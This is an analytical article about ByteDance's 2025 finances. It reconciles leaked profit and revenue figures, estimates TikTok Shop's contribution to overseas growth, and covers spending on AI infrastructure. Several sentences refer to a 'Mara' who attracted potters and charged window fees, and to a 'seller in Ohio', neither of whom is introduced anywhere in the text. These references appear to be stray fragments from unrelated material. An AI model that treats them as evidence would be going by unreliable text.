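Bloomberg's figure of $40 billion for the first three quarters of 2025 is harder to reconcile with the other figures. If it uses the same measure of profit as The Information's $42 billion, ByteDance made only $2 billion in the final quarter, after averaging more than $13 billion a quarter until then. This is not impossible, since the April sources said that AI spending surged late in the year.

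The half-year results make it unlikely that ByteDance had earned $40 billion by the end of September 2025. Profit in the first half of 2026 was $20 billion, down between 1% and 9% from a year earlier, which implies $20 billion to $22 billion in the first half of 2025. To reach $40 billion by the end of September, ByteDance would have had to make $18 billion to $20 billion in the third quarter, almost as much as in the previous six months. Profit would then have fallen to $2 billion in the fourth quarter and recovered to an average of $10 billion a quarter in early 2026. Nobody has reported a swing like that. If the profit reported by The Information was spread fairly evenly over the year, the nine-month total would have been $30 billion to $33 billion.

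The two outlets were therefore probably using different measures, or one of them had a wrong number. Wong and Lee write "net income" without defining it. Their figure might include gains on ByteDance's own investments, which companies such as Kuaishou leave out of adjusted profit, but this is a guess. Bloomberg's sources may also have been using IFRS profit before any large revaluation. The nine months ended in September, before Capital Today's purchase, so a charge based on the higher price would have fallen in the fourth quarter. The forecast of $50 billion for the year apparently did not allow for such a charge, although Bloomberg published it a month after the sale.

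Sacra combines the conflicting figures into one account, in which ByteDance earned about $40 billion in three quarters before a surge in AI investment wiped out most of the year's profit. This assumes that Bloomberg and the April sources meant the same thing by profit.

The Information's figures suggest that profitability weakened in late 2025, though by much less. Revenue grew about 30% to $120 billion in the first half of 2026, which implies about $92 billion in the first half of 2025 and $108 billion in the second. Profit was roughly $20 billion to $22 billion in each half, so the net margin fell from 22–24% to 19–20%. This is consistent with Li's admission that the operating margin fell in the second half.

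If the margin had stayed the same, ByteDance would have made roughly $2 billion to $6 billion more profit in the second half of 2025. The range is wide because the inputs are rounded. AI didn't cause all of the lost profit, since Li also blamed slower growth in Douyin's e-commerce business. But the estimate is a better guide to how much AI spending reduced 2025 profit than the $23 billion or more that the April headlines implied.

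## How much revenue grew at home and abroad

ByteDance's revenue grew by 27% to 29% in 2025 and reached roughly $200 billion. About $140 billion came from mainland China and nearly $60 billion from everywhere else. Like the profit figures, these totals come from leaks, but they are easier to trust because a change in the company's valuation doesn't affect revenue, and the growth rates leaked in April 2026 imply almost the same total that sources gave in September.

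### From growth rates to dollars

The April reports contained only percentages, so dollar amounts for 2025 have to be calculated from 2024 revenue. Bloomberg Law put that at $155 billion, including $39 billion from abroad. This gives an overseas share of 25.2%, in line with the 25% that the April sources gave for 2024. The Information has since repeated the $39 billion figure and describes it as primarily TikTok's revenue.

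The table below uses exactly 25% for that share, along with the April growth rates. Amounts are in billions of dollars and rounded, so they don't add up perfectly.

| | 2024 | Growth | 2025 (calculated) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic revenue | 116.3 | 20% | 139.5 | 23.3 |
| Overseas revenue | 38.8 | 50% | 58.1 | 19.4 |
| Total | 155.0 | 27.5% | 197.6 | 42.6 |

On these figures, 29.4% of ByteDance's revenue came from abroad in 2025.

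The Information's September total of about $200 billion, up 29%, is slightly higher, and 董 adds that the overseas share was around 30%. The Wall Street Journal gave the same totals for revenue and profit, according to *WSJ* (2026), a summary by the Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ. Both outlets may have spoken to the same people, but the Journal had also seen an internal memo about the value of employees' shares, so it had at least some access of its own.

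The gap between $197.6 billion and $200 billion is about 1%, which is small for a total calculated from three rounded numbers. The overseas share matches less well, because most of the April reports put it above 30% and the calculation falls just short of that. The outlets also differed slightly. Lv's source put the share at 30% rather than above 30%, and Caixin wrote that domestic revenue grew "nearly 20%" where others had "about 20%".

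Small differences like these can push the share above 30%. The next table starts with the calculation above, then changes one or two inputs. An overseas share of 25.4% in 2024 would still round to 25%.

| Overseas share in 2024 | Domestic growth | Overseas growth | Total growth | Overseas share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25.0% | 20% | 50% | 27.5% | 29.4% |
| 25.4% | 20% | 50% | 27.6% | 29.9% |
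| 25.4% | 18% | 50% | 26.1% | 30.2% |
| 25.4% | 20% | 54% | 28.6% | 30.4% |

Slower domestic growth raises the overseas share but moves total growth further from the 29% that The Information's sources gave. For the share to exceed 30% and total revenue to grow by about 29%, overseas revenue must have grown by around 54%, which would be odd to describe as "nearly 50%". The commentary on 虎嗅网 does put overseas growth above 50%, but its author may have calculated that from the September total.

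The figures from the two sets of sources probably differ for a mundane reason, such as different rounding or one set calculating growth in yuan and the other in dollars. The difference is a few billion dollars, much less than the gap of more than $30 billion between the profit figures.

### The $186 billion figure

Sacra pairs its lower estimate of $186 billion, a rise of roughly 20%, with growth of nearly 20% at home and nearly 50% abroad.

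ByteDance's revenue can't have grown by 20% in China and 50% abroad if the total was $186 billion, which is only about 20% more than in 2024. About 75% of revenue in 2024 came from China and 25% from abroad, so those growth rates would have raised the total by about 27.5%. If revenue abroad did grow by 50%, a total of $186 billion would leave only about $128 billion for China, up 10% instead of 20%.

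The $186 billion figure began as a forecast. In May 2025 Bloomberg, citing people familiar with ByteDance's finances, reported that the company expected sales to rise to roughly that amount from $155 billion. Tech Nuggets with Technology's blog post *Sources* (2025) preserves the headline and dates it to 16 May. KrASIA's *ByteDance targets 20% revenue growth in 2025* called the figure a target, and EMARKETER's *TikTok drives ByteDance to within $1 billion of Meta in 2025* reported it as the company's expectation. In December, Wong and Lee still called it a target and wrote that it was unclear how much revenue had actually risen.

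After 2025 ended, some writers began to treat ByteDance's revenue target of $186 billion as the result. Sacra's estimate is exactly that figure. 凤凰网's *TikTok欧洲和拉美营收91亿美元，首次盈利* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Forbes article about TikTok's European business, also mentions in passing that ByteDance reportedly had revenue of $186 billion in 2025. Neither source cites anyone who had seen the full-year accounts.

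The quarterly figures are also evidence against $186 billion. Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private companies, puts ByteDance's revenue in the first quarter of 2025 at about $43 billion, slightly above the $42.3 billion at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Sacra gives about $48 billion for the second quarter, up 25% from a year earlier. The total for the first half is therefore about $91 billion, within about 1% of the $92 billion implied by The Information's figures for early 2026.

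Revenue of $186 billion for the whole year would mean $95 billion in the second half, or $47.5 billion a quarter, slightly less than in the second quarter. That would be strange for a growing company that sells advertising and goods, because the second half includes China's Singles' Day sales in November and the Christmas season abroad. A total of $200 billion would mean $109 billion in the second half, or $54.5 billion a quarter, which is much easier to believe.

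Second-quarter revenue rose 25% to $48 billion, which implies about $38 billion in the second quarter of 2024. For the whole year to reach $200 billion, revenue in the other three quarters combined must have grown faster, by about 30%.

ByteDance therefore seems to have beaten its $186 billion revenue target by $12 billion to $14 billion. The target may have assumed a weak year in China. If the company expected its overseas revenue to grow by about half, it needed only 10% growth at home to reach the target.

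### China added more dollars than the rest of the world

Overseas revenue grew two and a half times as fast as domestic revenue, but China still added more revenue because it started from a base three times as large. Using the April growth rates, domestic revenue rose by about $23 billion and overseas revenue by about $19 billion, so China accounted for roughly 55% of the increase. Using the September totals, the increases were about $24 billion and $21 billion.

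Domestic revenue contributed 15 percentage points of the 27.5% total growth (three quarters of 20%), and overseas revenue contributed 12.5 (a quarter of 50%). Overseas revenue would have had to grow by 60% to add as much as domestic revenue did.

Most of ByteDance's additional revenue still came from Chinese advertisers, merchants and shoppers, although TikTok explains why the company grew by more than 20%. Many accounts of the results give a different impression. 虎嗅网, for instance, opens its commentary by claiming that TikTok is the main engine of ByteDance's growth. For covering AI spending, the dollar amounts matter more than the growth rates, because chips cost the same whichever market the money comes from.

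The pattern was similar a year earlier. Bloomberg Law reported that total revenue grew by 29% in 2024 and international revenue by 63%. Working back from those growth rates gives 2023 revenue of about $120 billion, with $24 billion from abroad and $96 billion from China. In 2024, revenue then rose by $15 billion abroad and by almost $20 billion in China.

By this calculation, domestic revenue grew by about 20% in 2024, almost exactly the same rate as in 2025. Growth therefore didn't slow in 2025, although the title of Bloomberg Law's article refers to a slowing Chinese business. It had presumably been faster before 2024. Overseas growth fell from 63% to around 50%, but overseas revenue rose by more dollars than in 2024 because it started from a larger base.

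### What grew in China

No leaked figures show how much of the 20% domestic growth came from advertising, commerce or local services. The pseudonymous author of the WeChat account 25号观察, "Mr.25", estimated on 虎嗅网 that advertising grew by 10% to 20%, working backwards from the GMV of the other two businesses.

The author doesn't show the working, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose advertising makes up 70% of domestic revenue, commerce 20% and local services 10% (invented proportions). If revenue grew as fast as GMV, the 30% rise in commerce contributed 6 percentage points to domestic growth and the 50% rise in local services 5 more. Advertising has to grow by about 13% to supply the other 9 points. With proportions of 80%, 15% and 5%, it has to grow by about 16%. Both results fall inside the author's range.

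Revenue may have grown more slowly than GMV, especially in local services. According to the commentary, Douyin expanded aggressively there while China's food-delivery companies were competing for customers. Douyin might well have lowered its commissions to win over restaurants, as Mara did to attract more potters. If so, revenue from local services grew by less than 50%, and advertising must have grown faster to make up the difference.

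The three businesses also don't account for all of ByteDance's revenue. Sacra attributes about 26% of the total to live broadcasting, which includes the virtual gifts that viewers buy, and Volcano Engine sells cloud services to Chinese companies. The advertising estimate is therefore a rough but sensible guess.

Other reports support the idea that advertising grew more slowly than the rest. In May 2025, KrASIA mentioned slowing demand for advertising on Douyin, and in December Wong and Lee described the app as struggling with weak consumption and advertising spending in China. In the post that The Standard reported, Li Liang acknowledged that commerce also slowed in the second half of the year. Growth may therefore have been above the annual average of 20% early in the year and below it later, and the slowdown continued into 2026.

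Even so, Douyin's shopping business is so large that moderate growth there involves a lot of money. Published figures for its size conflict. Contrary Research gives GMV of more than $374 billion for 2023 but only 490 billion yuan, or $69 billion, for 2024. Sacra gives an undated figure of more than $200 billion. Sales at a growing business are unlikely to fall by four fifths in a year, so Contrary Research's 2024 figure should probably be 490 billion dollars, not yuan. In that case GMV grew by 31% in 2024, and a further rise of close to 30% would have taken it past $600 billion in 2025, more than six times the GMV reported for TikTok Shop.

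### The accounts of TikTok's British company

British law requires an auditor to check the group accounts that TikTok's main British company files with Companies House, because the group is so large. According to 凤凰网's summary of the Forbes article, revenue rose 45.7% in 2025.

Reports differ on which countries the accounts cover. The Brussels Times refers to Britain and the European Union, 凤凰网 adds Latin America, and Sacra adds Africa as well. The accounts certainly cover more than Britain, because the company owns subsidiaries elsewhere. One is TikTok Germany, based in Berlin. Its *Jahresabschluss zum Geschäftsjahr vom 01.01.2024 bis zum 31.12.2024* (2025) states that the British company is the subsidiary's only shareholder and that the subsidiary exists mainly to provide its parent with services such as marketing.

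凤凰网 gives revenue of $9.1 billion for 2025, compared with $4.5 billion in earlier years. The $4.5 billion can't be the 2024 figure if revenue grew by 45.7%, because it would mean revenue had doubled. Growth of 45.7% implies 2024 revenue of about $6.25 billion. EMARKETER's *TikTok non-US revenues surge 38% despite headwinds*, which cites an earlier Forbes report on the British filings, gives a figure close to that, $6.3 billion.

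The $4.5 billion appears to be the revenue for 2023. The Keyword's *TikTok Europe revenue grows 38% to $6.3B in 2024* reports 75% growth for 2023, which would bring the $2.6 billion reported for 2022 to $4.55 billion. The Brussels Times gives $9.2 billion for 2025, which is probably the better rounding, since $6.3 billion plus 45.7% is $9.18 billion.

| Year | Revenue | Growth | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
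| 2022 | $2.6 billion | | |
| 2023 | about $4.6 billion (calculated) | 75% | pre-tax loss of $1.47 billion |
| 2024 | $6.3 billion | 38% | pre-tax loss of $616 million |
| 2025 | $9.2 billion | 46% | profit of $452 million before interest and tax |

The last column mixes two measures. The 2024 figure comparable with 2025 is the operating loss of $485 million. The operating result improved by about $940 million in 2025 while revenue rose by $2.9 billion, so roughly a third of the additional revenue turned into profit, even though the company set aside more than $1 billion for legal cases and fines. TikTok said that revenue had grown much faster than costs.

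This gives some support to the idea that overseas growth can help pay for AI, but the sums are small so far. The British group brought in 4.6% of ByteDance's revenue in 2025, and its profit was about 1% of the $42 billion that The Information's sources reported for the whole company. The revenue figure is more informative, because a subsidiary's profit depends on what it pays other parts of the group for software and services.

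The Irish Times reports that legal provisions at TikTok's Irish arm rose to more than €900 million, close to the amount that the British group set aside. The British accounts therefore most likely include the Irish company, so the Irish accounts probably don't provide a second check, and adding the two together would count the same business twice.

If overseas revenue as a whole grew by 50% and the British group's by 46%, the rest must have grown by about 51%, a similar rate. The rest was much larger than the British group's revenue, at about $49 billion in 2025, and most of it probably came from the United States. Sacra estimates that the United States brought in $27 billion in 2024, or 69% of overseas revenue that year, while Contrary Research's estimate of 15% of group revenue works out at about $23 billion. American law doesn't generally require private companies to publish their accounts,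 so the leaks are the only evidence of how fast revenue grew in TikTok's largest market.

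## How much of the overseas growth came from TikTok Shop

TikTok Shop's fees on sales probably supplied about a fifth of the $19 billion rise in ByteDance's overseas revenue in 2025. If we include the advertising its merchants bought, the share could be close to half. The April reports called TikTok Shop the main driver of overseas growth. Whether they were right depends largely on how we classify that advertising, but also on TikTok Shop's 2025 GMV, estimates of which range from $64 billion to nearly $100 billion.

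### One sale through TikTok Shop

Sellers list products on TikTok Shop, and creators post videos that link to them. Viewers can buy the products without leaving TikTok. In the United States, videos brought in half of TikTok Shop's GMV in 2025, live streams 14%, and the app's shop tab, where people browse product pages, the other 36%. These figures come from *TikTok Shop U.S.'s GMV grew 68% to reach US$15.1B in 2025*, the research firm Momentum Works' summary of its report with the data company Tabcut.

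beBOLD Digital's *TikTok Shop’s Reported 8% Referral Fee Puts New Pressure on Seller Margins*, from an agency that advises online sellers, works through the costs of a $25 product. The table applies them to the lamp and adds $2.50 of advertising, an invented amount that the seller pays TikTok to show the video to more people.

| Part of the $25 | Amount | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the lamp | $9.00 | its supplier |
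| Shipping | $4.50 | a delivery company, or TikTok |
| Creator's commission (15%) | $3.75 | the creator |
| TikTok's referral fee (6%) | $1.50 | TikTok |
| Advertising | $2.50 | TikTok |
| What remains | $3.75 | the seller |

ByteDance's revenue from the lamp is $1.50, a take rate of 6%, if we count only the referral fee. Including the advertising, it is $4.00, or 16%. Sellers can also pay TikTok to store, pack and send their goods. If this seller does so, and ByteDance records the whole shipping charge as revenue, the total rises to $8.50, or 34%. But most of the extra $4.50 would go to warehouse staff and delivery companies, so the higher take rate would add little profit.

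*TikTok Shop Seller Costs in the US (2026)* (2026), by FastMoss, a firm that analyses TikTok Shop data, puts the cost of selling at about 30% of the price. That total is more than TikTok takes, because it includes creators' commissions, often 10% to 20%, which aren't ByteDance's revenue.

TikTok also pays for some discounts. If it takes $5 off the lamp, the buyer pays $20, but the seller still receives $25 before fees. According to beBOLD Digital, TikTok calculates its referral fee on the customer's payment plus any discount it has funded, so the fee stays at $1.50. TikTok has then spent $5 to earn $4. Depending on the terms, its accountants may deduct the $5 from revenue or record it as a marketing cost. Deducting it makes the take rate much lower but doesn't change the profit.

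If the buyer returns the lamp, TikTok refunds 80% of the fee and keeps the rest, 30 cents here, as an administration charge, according to *TikTok Shop Fees Explained* from the fee calculator site TikProfitCalc. The full $25 may still count towards GMV.

### What TikTok charges in each market

American sellers paid 2% until April 2024, when TikTok raised the fee to 6%. Tech.co's *This Year, TikTok Shop Is Hiking Its US Seller Fees* reported that a rise to 8% would follow in July. TikTok seems to have dropped the July increase. According to beBOLD Digital, the rates TikTok published in May 2026 were still 6% for most products and 5% for some jewellery and second-hand items. Independent guides for sellers report that the fee for most non-food products rose to 8% on 4 August 2026, too late to affect the results for 2025.

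TikProfitCalc reports that the fee is 9% in Britain and the European Union. British sellers pay separately for payment processing. The EU rate was 5% when the service opened there, so TikTok appears to start with low fees to attract merchants and raise them later.

Southeast Asia has the most complicated fees and, in places, the highest. In September 2024 TikTok raised its transaction fee in Malaysia from 2.16% to 3.78% (The Star, *TikTok Shop to increase seller transaction fees*, 2024). It also charges a commission that varies by product, and a year later it raised the maximum to 15.66% for ordinary shops and 18.90% for shops in TikTok Shop Mall, the section for brands and authorised retailers (TechNave, *TikTok will raise its commission fees for local sellers*). The transaction fees include Malaysia's 8% sales tax, which goes to the government. The commissions probably do too, because removing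 the tax leaves round figures of 14.5% and 17.5%.

Fees in the region have kept rising. SellerLab's *TikTok Shop Vietnam Fee Alert* (2026) reports that the transaction fee in Vietnam went from 5% to 6% in May 2026.

*TikTok Shop Watch #5*, Sander's mid-2025 study of the region, puts TikTok's commission much lower, at 2%. It also reports that TikTok's total charges had risen to about the level of Shopee's, so the 2% is probably an older rate or only one of several fees.

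We can estimate a rough worldwide average by applying a take rate of 6% to American sales, 9% to sales in Europe and other smaller markets, and an assumed 10% to sales in Southeast Asia. Weighted by the GMV that Momentum Works reports for each region, these rates average about 9% for 2025. A take rate of 10% is therefore a reasonable round figure for fees alone, while 20% would have to include substantial advertising or delivery revenue.

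Future take rates may be harder to interpret, because a charge on sellers could raise TikTok's reported revenue without leaving it any more money. In 2026 TikTok set a fixed charge of 3.5% of GMV for shops that join its Smart Promotion programme, rising to 4.5% during big campaigns such as Black Friday. Shopifreaks' *TikTok Shop’s Smart Promotion now charges sellers a fixed 3.5%* (2026) reports that TikTok returns at least as much in discounts or advertising credits.

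### Why estimates of GMV differ by $36 billion

If TikTok Shop's GMV was nearly $100 billion in 2025 after growing by nearly 70%, it must have been about $59 billion in 2024. Independent estimates for 2024 are far lower. Momentum Works and Tabcut put it at $33.2 billion, according to the technology news site TechNode Global. Cube Asia, which analyses online shopping in Southeast Asia, cites a LatePost estimate of $40 billion.

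The gap persists in 2025, for which Momentum Works reports $64.3 billion. However, it estimates growth of 94%, which is higher than the leaked figure.

TikTok doesn't publish the total, but its app shows each product's price and the number sold. The Keyword's *TikTok Shop tops $19 billion in Q3 global sales* explains that outside firms use these numbers to estimate GMV. One of them, EchoTik, estimated $19 billion for the third quarter of 2025, which fits Momentum Works' total much better than the leaked total. Two differences in what people count may explain most of the disagreement.

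Estimates of TikTok Shop's GMV differ partly because some include cancelled and returned orders. Cube Asia estimates that GMV in 2024 was $42 billion with these orders and $33 billion without them. Momentum Works' figures seem to exclude them. Its 2024 estimate for the United States is $9 billion, while Cube Asia's is $10 billion with these orders and $9 billion without them. For Southeast Asia, Sander reports $32 billion with these orders and $24.4 billion without them. Momentum Works' estimate is $22.6 billion, according to Index.vn's *Competition between TikTok Shop and Shopee intensifies*.

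The other is Tokopedia, an Indonesian marketplace. It merged with TikTok Shop's local business after a temporary ban on TikTok Shop in 2023, and TikTok now owns 75.01% of it, according to Quartr's *PT GoTo Gojek Tokopedia (GOTO) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2025). People who have seen ByteDance's internal results may well have seen figures that combine the two businesses, while outside firms that track products in the TikTok app would miss sales on Tokopedia. Sander writes that even TikTok Shop's own system failed to record some sales after the merger, because TikTok sent some shoppers to Tokopedia.

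Tokopedia's GMV can be estimated from Momentum Works' research on Southeast Asia. In 2024 TikTok Shop and Tokopedia together had 27.6% of a $128.4 billion market, or $35.4 billion. Subtracting TikTok Shop's $22.6 billion leaves $12.8 billion for Tokopedia. In 2025 their combined GMV was 65.7% of Shopee's $83.2 billion, or $54.7 billion. Subtracting TikTok Shop's $45.6 billion leaves about $9.1 billion for Tokopedia. The fall is plausible, since Momentum Works' *Southeast Asia's platform ecommerce reaches US$157.6B in 2025* refers to the "rationalisation" of Tokopedia's GMV.

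The next table starts with Momentum Works' totals and broadens what they cover in two steps. The second step assumes that cancellations and returns add 27% in both years, as Cube Asia estimated for 2024.

| What the total includes | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum Works' estimate | $33.2 billion | $64.3 billion | 94% |
| The same plus Tokopedia (calculated) | $46.0 billion | $73.4 billion | 59% |
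| The same plus Tokopedia, cancellations and returns (calculated) | $58.6 billion | $93.4 billion | 59% |
| Leaked figures | $59 billion (calculated) | nearly $100 billion | nearly 70% |

The calculated totals are close to the leaked ones in both years. The calculated growth of 59% is too low, but if cancelled and returned orders rose from 21% of GMV in 2024 to 26% in 2025, the 2025 total would be $99 billion and growth would be 69%. Such a rise is plausible for a service that was quickly gaining first-time customers.

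One good reason to doubt this explanation is that its last step may count cancelled, returned and refunded orders twice. Bain's *Is Your Brand Ready for TikTok Shop* includes a chart that draws partly on Momentum Works' data, and a note under the chart defines GMV as including these orders. If Momentum Works had already counted them, Tokopedia would explain only $9 billion of the $36 billion gap in 2025.

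The leaked total also fits poorly with other things Xiao's sources said. They ranked TikTok Shop behind eBay for the year, but eBay's sales were $20.1 billion in the third quarter, or roughly $80 billion at an annual rate. With nearly $100 billion, TikTok Shop would have ranked ahead. The sources also put TikTok Shop's GMV in the fourth quarter at over $25 billion. If it was only slightly over, the other three quarters must have averaged almost as much, so sales would have hardly grown during the year, even with Black Friday. The sources may have used a wide measure for the annual total and a narrower one for the comparisons.

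By Momentum Works' measure, TikTok Shop is on track to pass $100 billion in gross merchandise value (GMV) a year later, in 2026. GMV was $50.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up 92%, according to *TikTok Shop on track to surpass US$100 billion GMV globally in 2026*.

A total that excludes cancelled and returned orders is the better starting point for estimating revenue, because TikTok earns almost nothing from those orders.

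### Where sales grew

About 70% of TikTok Shop's sales in 2025 were in Southeast Asia. GMV there doubled, accounting for $23 billion of the $31 billion worldwide increase, according to Momentum Works. GMV in Indonesia alone reached $13.1 billion, TechNode Global reports. Shopee still led in all six countries, but TikTok Shop and Tokopedia together raised their share of the region's market from about 28% to 35% (calculated from Momentum Works' figures).

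These are mostly small purchases. TikTok's average order in the region was worth $8.10, compared with $14.10 at Shopee, according to Sander.

Estimates of TikTok Shop's 2025 sales in the United States are close, but estimates of its growth there differ a lot. Emarketer's *TikTok Shop Makes Up Nearly 20% of Social Commerce in 2025* (2025) puts growth at 108% and sales at $15.82 billion, while Momentum Works puts growth at 68% and sales at $15.1 billion. The growth rates differ mainly because Emarketer's figures imply 2024 sales of $7.6 billion, while Momentum Works gives $9 billion.

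TikTok Shop opened in the United States in September 2023, so 2024 was its first full year there and was probably hard to measure. Emarketer published its figure in early December 2025, before the year's sales were complete, so the 108% that Cheng presents as an actual result was a forecast.

American growth sped up afterwards. Momentum Works reports that GMV rose by 103% in the first half of 2026, to $11.8 billion. In *TikTok Shop’s growth points to a bigger role*, Emarketer forecasts $23.41 billion for the whole of 2026, up 48%. That forecast looks low, since sales had reached about half of it by mid-year, before the Christmas season.

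TikTok Shop is small outside Southeast Asia and the United States. Subtracting those two markets from Momentum Works' worldwide total leaves $3.6 billion for Europe, Japan and Latin America together. Brazil accounted for $0.4 billion of this within months of opening, according to DealStreetAsia's *TikTok Shop hits $15.1b GMV in US as SEA doubles to $45.6b*. Cheng reports that Brazilian GMV grew about 25 times in the first three months, but Brazil still made up less than 1% of the worldwide total.

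Without Brazil, GMV in these smaller markets doubled from about $1.6 billion to $3.2 billion. European sales may have doubled, but the higher figure also includes Japan, another market new in 2025, and doesn't separate it from Europe. Even very fast growth in Europe or Japan could have added only a few hundred million dollars to ByteDance's revenue that year.

### Whether TikTok Shop was the main driver

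TikTok Shop's GMV rose by about $41 billion in 2025, according to the leaked figures. A take rate of 10% on that increase would bring in about $4 billion of additional revenue, and a take rate of 20% about $8 billion. TikTok Shop would need a take rate of about 24% to supply half of the $19.4 billion increase in overseas revenue, or 31% based on Momentum Works' smaller figures.

These calculations assume the take rate stayed the same, but TikTok was raising its fees. A higher rate applies to all of the year's sales, not only the additional ones, so it can matter as much as growth in GMV. Using the leaked figures, if the rate rose from 10% to 15%, revenue would go from $5.9 billion to $15 billion, an increase of $9.1 billion.

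| Take rate in 2024 | Take rate in 2025 | Revenue increase, leaked GMV | Revenue increase, Momentum Works' GMV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | $4.1 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 20% | 20% | $8.2 billion | $6.2 billion |
| 10% | 15% | $9.1 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 10% | 20% | $14.1 billion | $9.5 billion |

TikTok Shop accounts for about half of the overseas increase on both sets of figures only in the last row, which assumes that the take rate doubled in one year. That seems unlikely, because the American fee was 6% for all of 2025 and most of 2024, and Malaysia's higher commissions took effect only in mid-September.

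TikTok's advertising revenue probably grew by more than TikTok Shop's fees did. One estimate puts 2025 advertising revenue at $33.1 billion, up $9.5 billion, or about 40%. *TikTok Ad Revenue Statistics 2026*, from the marketing blog BloggersIdeas, describes this figure as a projection, so it isn't a reported result.

The $33.1 billion estimate may have come from Emarketer. Tubefilter's *TikTok may be big in Asia* (2025) reports Emarketer's finding that American users generate 41% of TikTok's advertising revenue, and Digital Thrive AI's *TikTok's $30 Billion Ad Boom Faces US Uncertainty* gives Emarketer's American forecast as $14.03 billion. These figures imply about $34 billion worldwide. The two totals differ, but $33.1 billion could be another version of the same forecast, since forecasters revise their numbers during the year.

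A rival forecast from the advertising research firm WARC has almost the same total for 2025 but much slower growth, because its figure for 2024 is higher. Advanced Television's *Forecast* reports that WARC expected $32.4 billion, up 24.5%, or $6.4 billion, if the United States didn't ban the app. Estimates of American sales on TikTok Shop also differ mainly in their figures for 2024.

The contrast between TikTok Shop and advertising is sharpest in the United States, where the fee and the sales are fairly well established. A 6% fee on American sales of $15.1 billion brought in about $0.9 billion, roughly $0.4 billion more than in 2024. Emarketer expected TikTok's American advertising revenue to grow by 22.3%, which would add about $2.6 billion, more than six times the increase in fees.

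### Who gets the credit for merchants' advertising

A forecast of TikTok's advertising revenue will include the $2.50 that the lamp's seller spent on ads. An analyst estimating what ByteDance earns from TikTok Shop may also include it in the take rate, as Mara did with her window fees. Adding the two figures would then count the $2.50 twice.

TikTok's products don't clearly separate advertising from shopping. According to Sacra, its GMV Max tool is part of the system for buying ads and also appears in the Indonesian seller centre, beside the tools for live selling. The two also overlap for users. In an Edison Research survey reported by Tubefilter, 83% of American TikTok users had taken some relevant action after seeing an ad there, and 43% of those had bought something.

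Crediting TikTok Shop with all of its merchants' advertising overstates how much the service added, because some merchants would have bought ads anyway and sent viewers to their own websites. Crediting it with some of that advertising is reasonable, though. The seller in Ohio might never have advertised on TikTok if people couldn't buy the lamp there.

Counting merchants' advertising as part of TikTok Shop's contribution can change the answer. Suppose fees from TikTok Shop rose by $3.1 billion and all TikTok advertising by $9.5 billion. If TikTok Shop's merchants supplied more than $3.2 billion of the advertising increase, their ads and fees together added more revenue than all other advertising. To reach $3.2 billion, merchants would have to spend about 10% of their additional sales on ads, the same proportion as in the lamp example. That is plausible, but neither TikTok nor the forecasters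 separate merchants' advertising from the rest.

So the April sources' claim is defensible if "driver" includes everything merchants pay TikTok, but probably wrong if it means only fees on sales.

If fees added $3 billion to $4 billion and advertising $6 billion to $10 billion, another $6 billion to $10 billion of the overseas increase must have come from other sources. Virtual gifts, delivery charges and ByteDance's other foreign apps could all have contributed. The forecasts of advertising revenue may also have been too low, in which case advertising accounted for more of the increase than estimated here.

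### What TikTok Shop earned after its costs

Cheng's sources said that TikTok as a whole made a substantial profit in 2025, helped by TikTok Shop's growth, but they gave no amount. According to Sander's mid-2025 study, TikTok Shop was losing money in both the United States and Southeast Asia, which together account for more than 90% of its sales.

Both reports can be right, because TikTok could make enough from advertising to cover TikTok Shop's losses. Showing one more ad costs TikTok very little, while one more sale may involve a discount, a delivery subsidy and a refund.

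According to Sander, TikTok discounts everyday goods so that people get into the habit of buying from it. A pack of toilet paper sells for about $1.20 in the region, and taking 12 cents off is enough to attract shoppers who watch prices. New customers can also receive about 50 cents towards delivery, which is 6% of an average order. By early 2025 TikTok's customers in the region were making 3.9 purchases every six months, up from an average of 1.5 in 2023, but Shopee's were making 5.5.

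Sander puts TikTok's subsidies in Southeast Asia at about 20% of sales, ten times the 2% commission. The two figures can't both have been averages for 2025. A 20% subsidy on $45.6 billion of sales would have cost $9.1 billion, more than a fifth of the $42 billion profit that The Information's sources reported for all of ByteDance. Sellers in Malaysia were also already paying much more than 2%. The 20% may have applied only to the largest discounts, or to an earlier period when TikTok was trying harder to win customers.

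The losses were probably shrinking. Cube Asia said TikTok Shop was moving slowly but steadily towards profitability by raising its commissions. In the United States, TikTok had begun to limit subsidies to the best-selling products, Tech.co reported. In Indonesia, it was cutting the combined staff of TikTok Shop and Tokopedia from about 5,000 towards 2,500, according to Sander. But subsidies and vouchers were still keeping prices low across Southeast Asia in 2025, according to Momentum Works.

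Higher fees can raise profit quickly. If TikTok Shop's average fee rises by two percentage points and sales don't suffer, it earns about $1.3 billion more on Momentum Works' 2025 GMV figure, with almost no extra costs. But merchants may respond by raising prices or leaving. In Indonesia, according to Sander, thousands of Tokopedia merchants moved to a little-known rival called Toco after the merger, complaining of higher fees and advertising costs.

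In 2025, $1 billion of advertising revenue therefore left ByteDance with more money for AI than $1 billion of TikTok Shop fees did. TikTok Shop may have contributed most to profit that year through the ads its merchants bought, provided that this ad revenue exceeded what TikTok spent on discounts and delivery.

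## What ByteDance spent on AI in 2025 and when it reduces profit

ByteDance probably spent $21 billion to $25 billion on chips, servers and data centres in 2025, about twice as much as in 2024. Depreciation spreads that cost over several years, so only a few billion dollars of it would have reduced 2025 profit. Salaries, rented computing and advertising for Doubao reduce profit sooner, but the leaks don't include a total for them.

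### Capital expenditure in 2025

The Financial Times reported on 23 December 2025 that ByteDance was investing 150 billion yuan (about $21 billion) in AI infrastructure that year. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, according to Zhang and Xing's *ByteDance Targets RMB 160bn Capital Expenditure for AI in 2026*. With a week of the year left, the total is unlikely to have changed much.

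In May 2026, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) described a possible $70 billion budget, more than double the previous year's. That would put ByteDance's 2025 spending below $35 billion. Asia Tech Review's *ByteDance hikes its AI spending to $70 billion in 2026*, a newsletter's account of the same story, puts it at around $25 billion.

If ByteDance spent $25 billion, $70 billion would be nearly three times as much, which makes "more than double" an odd description. Asia Tech Review gives the range under discussion as $59 billion to $74 billion, and the low end is 2.4 times $25 billion. Bloomberg may have been describing the low end, or ByteDance may have spent somewhat more than $25 billion.

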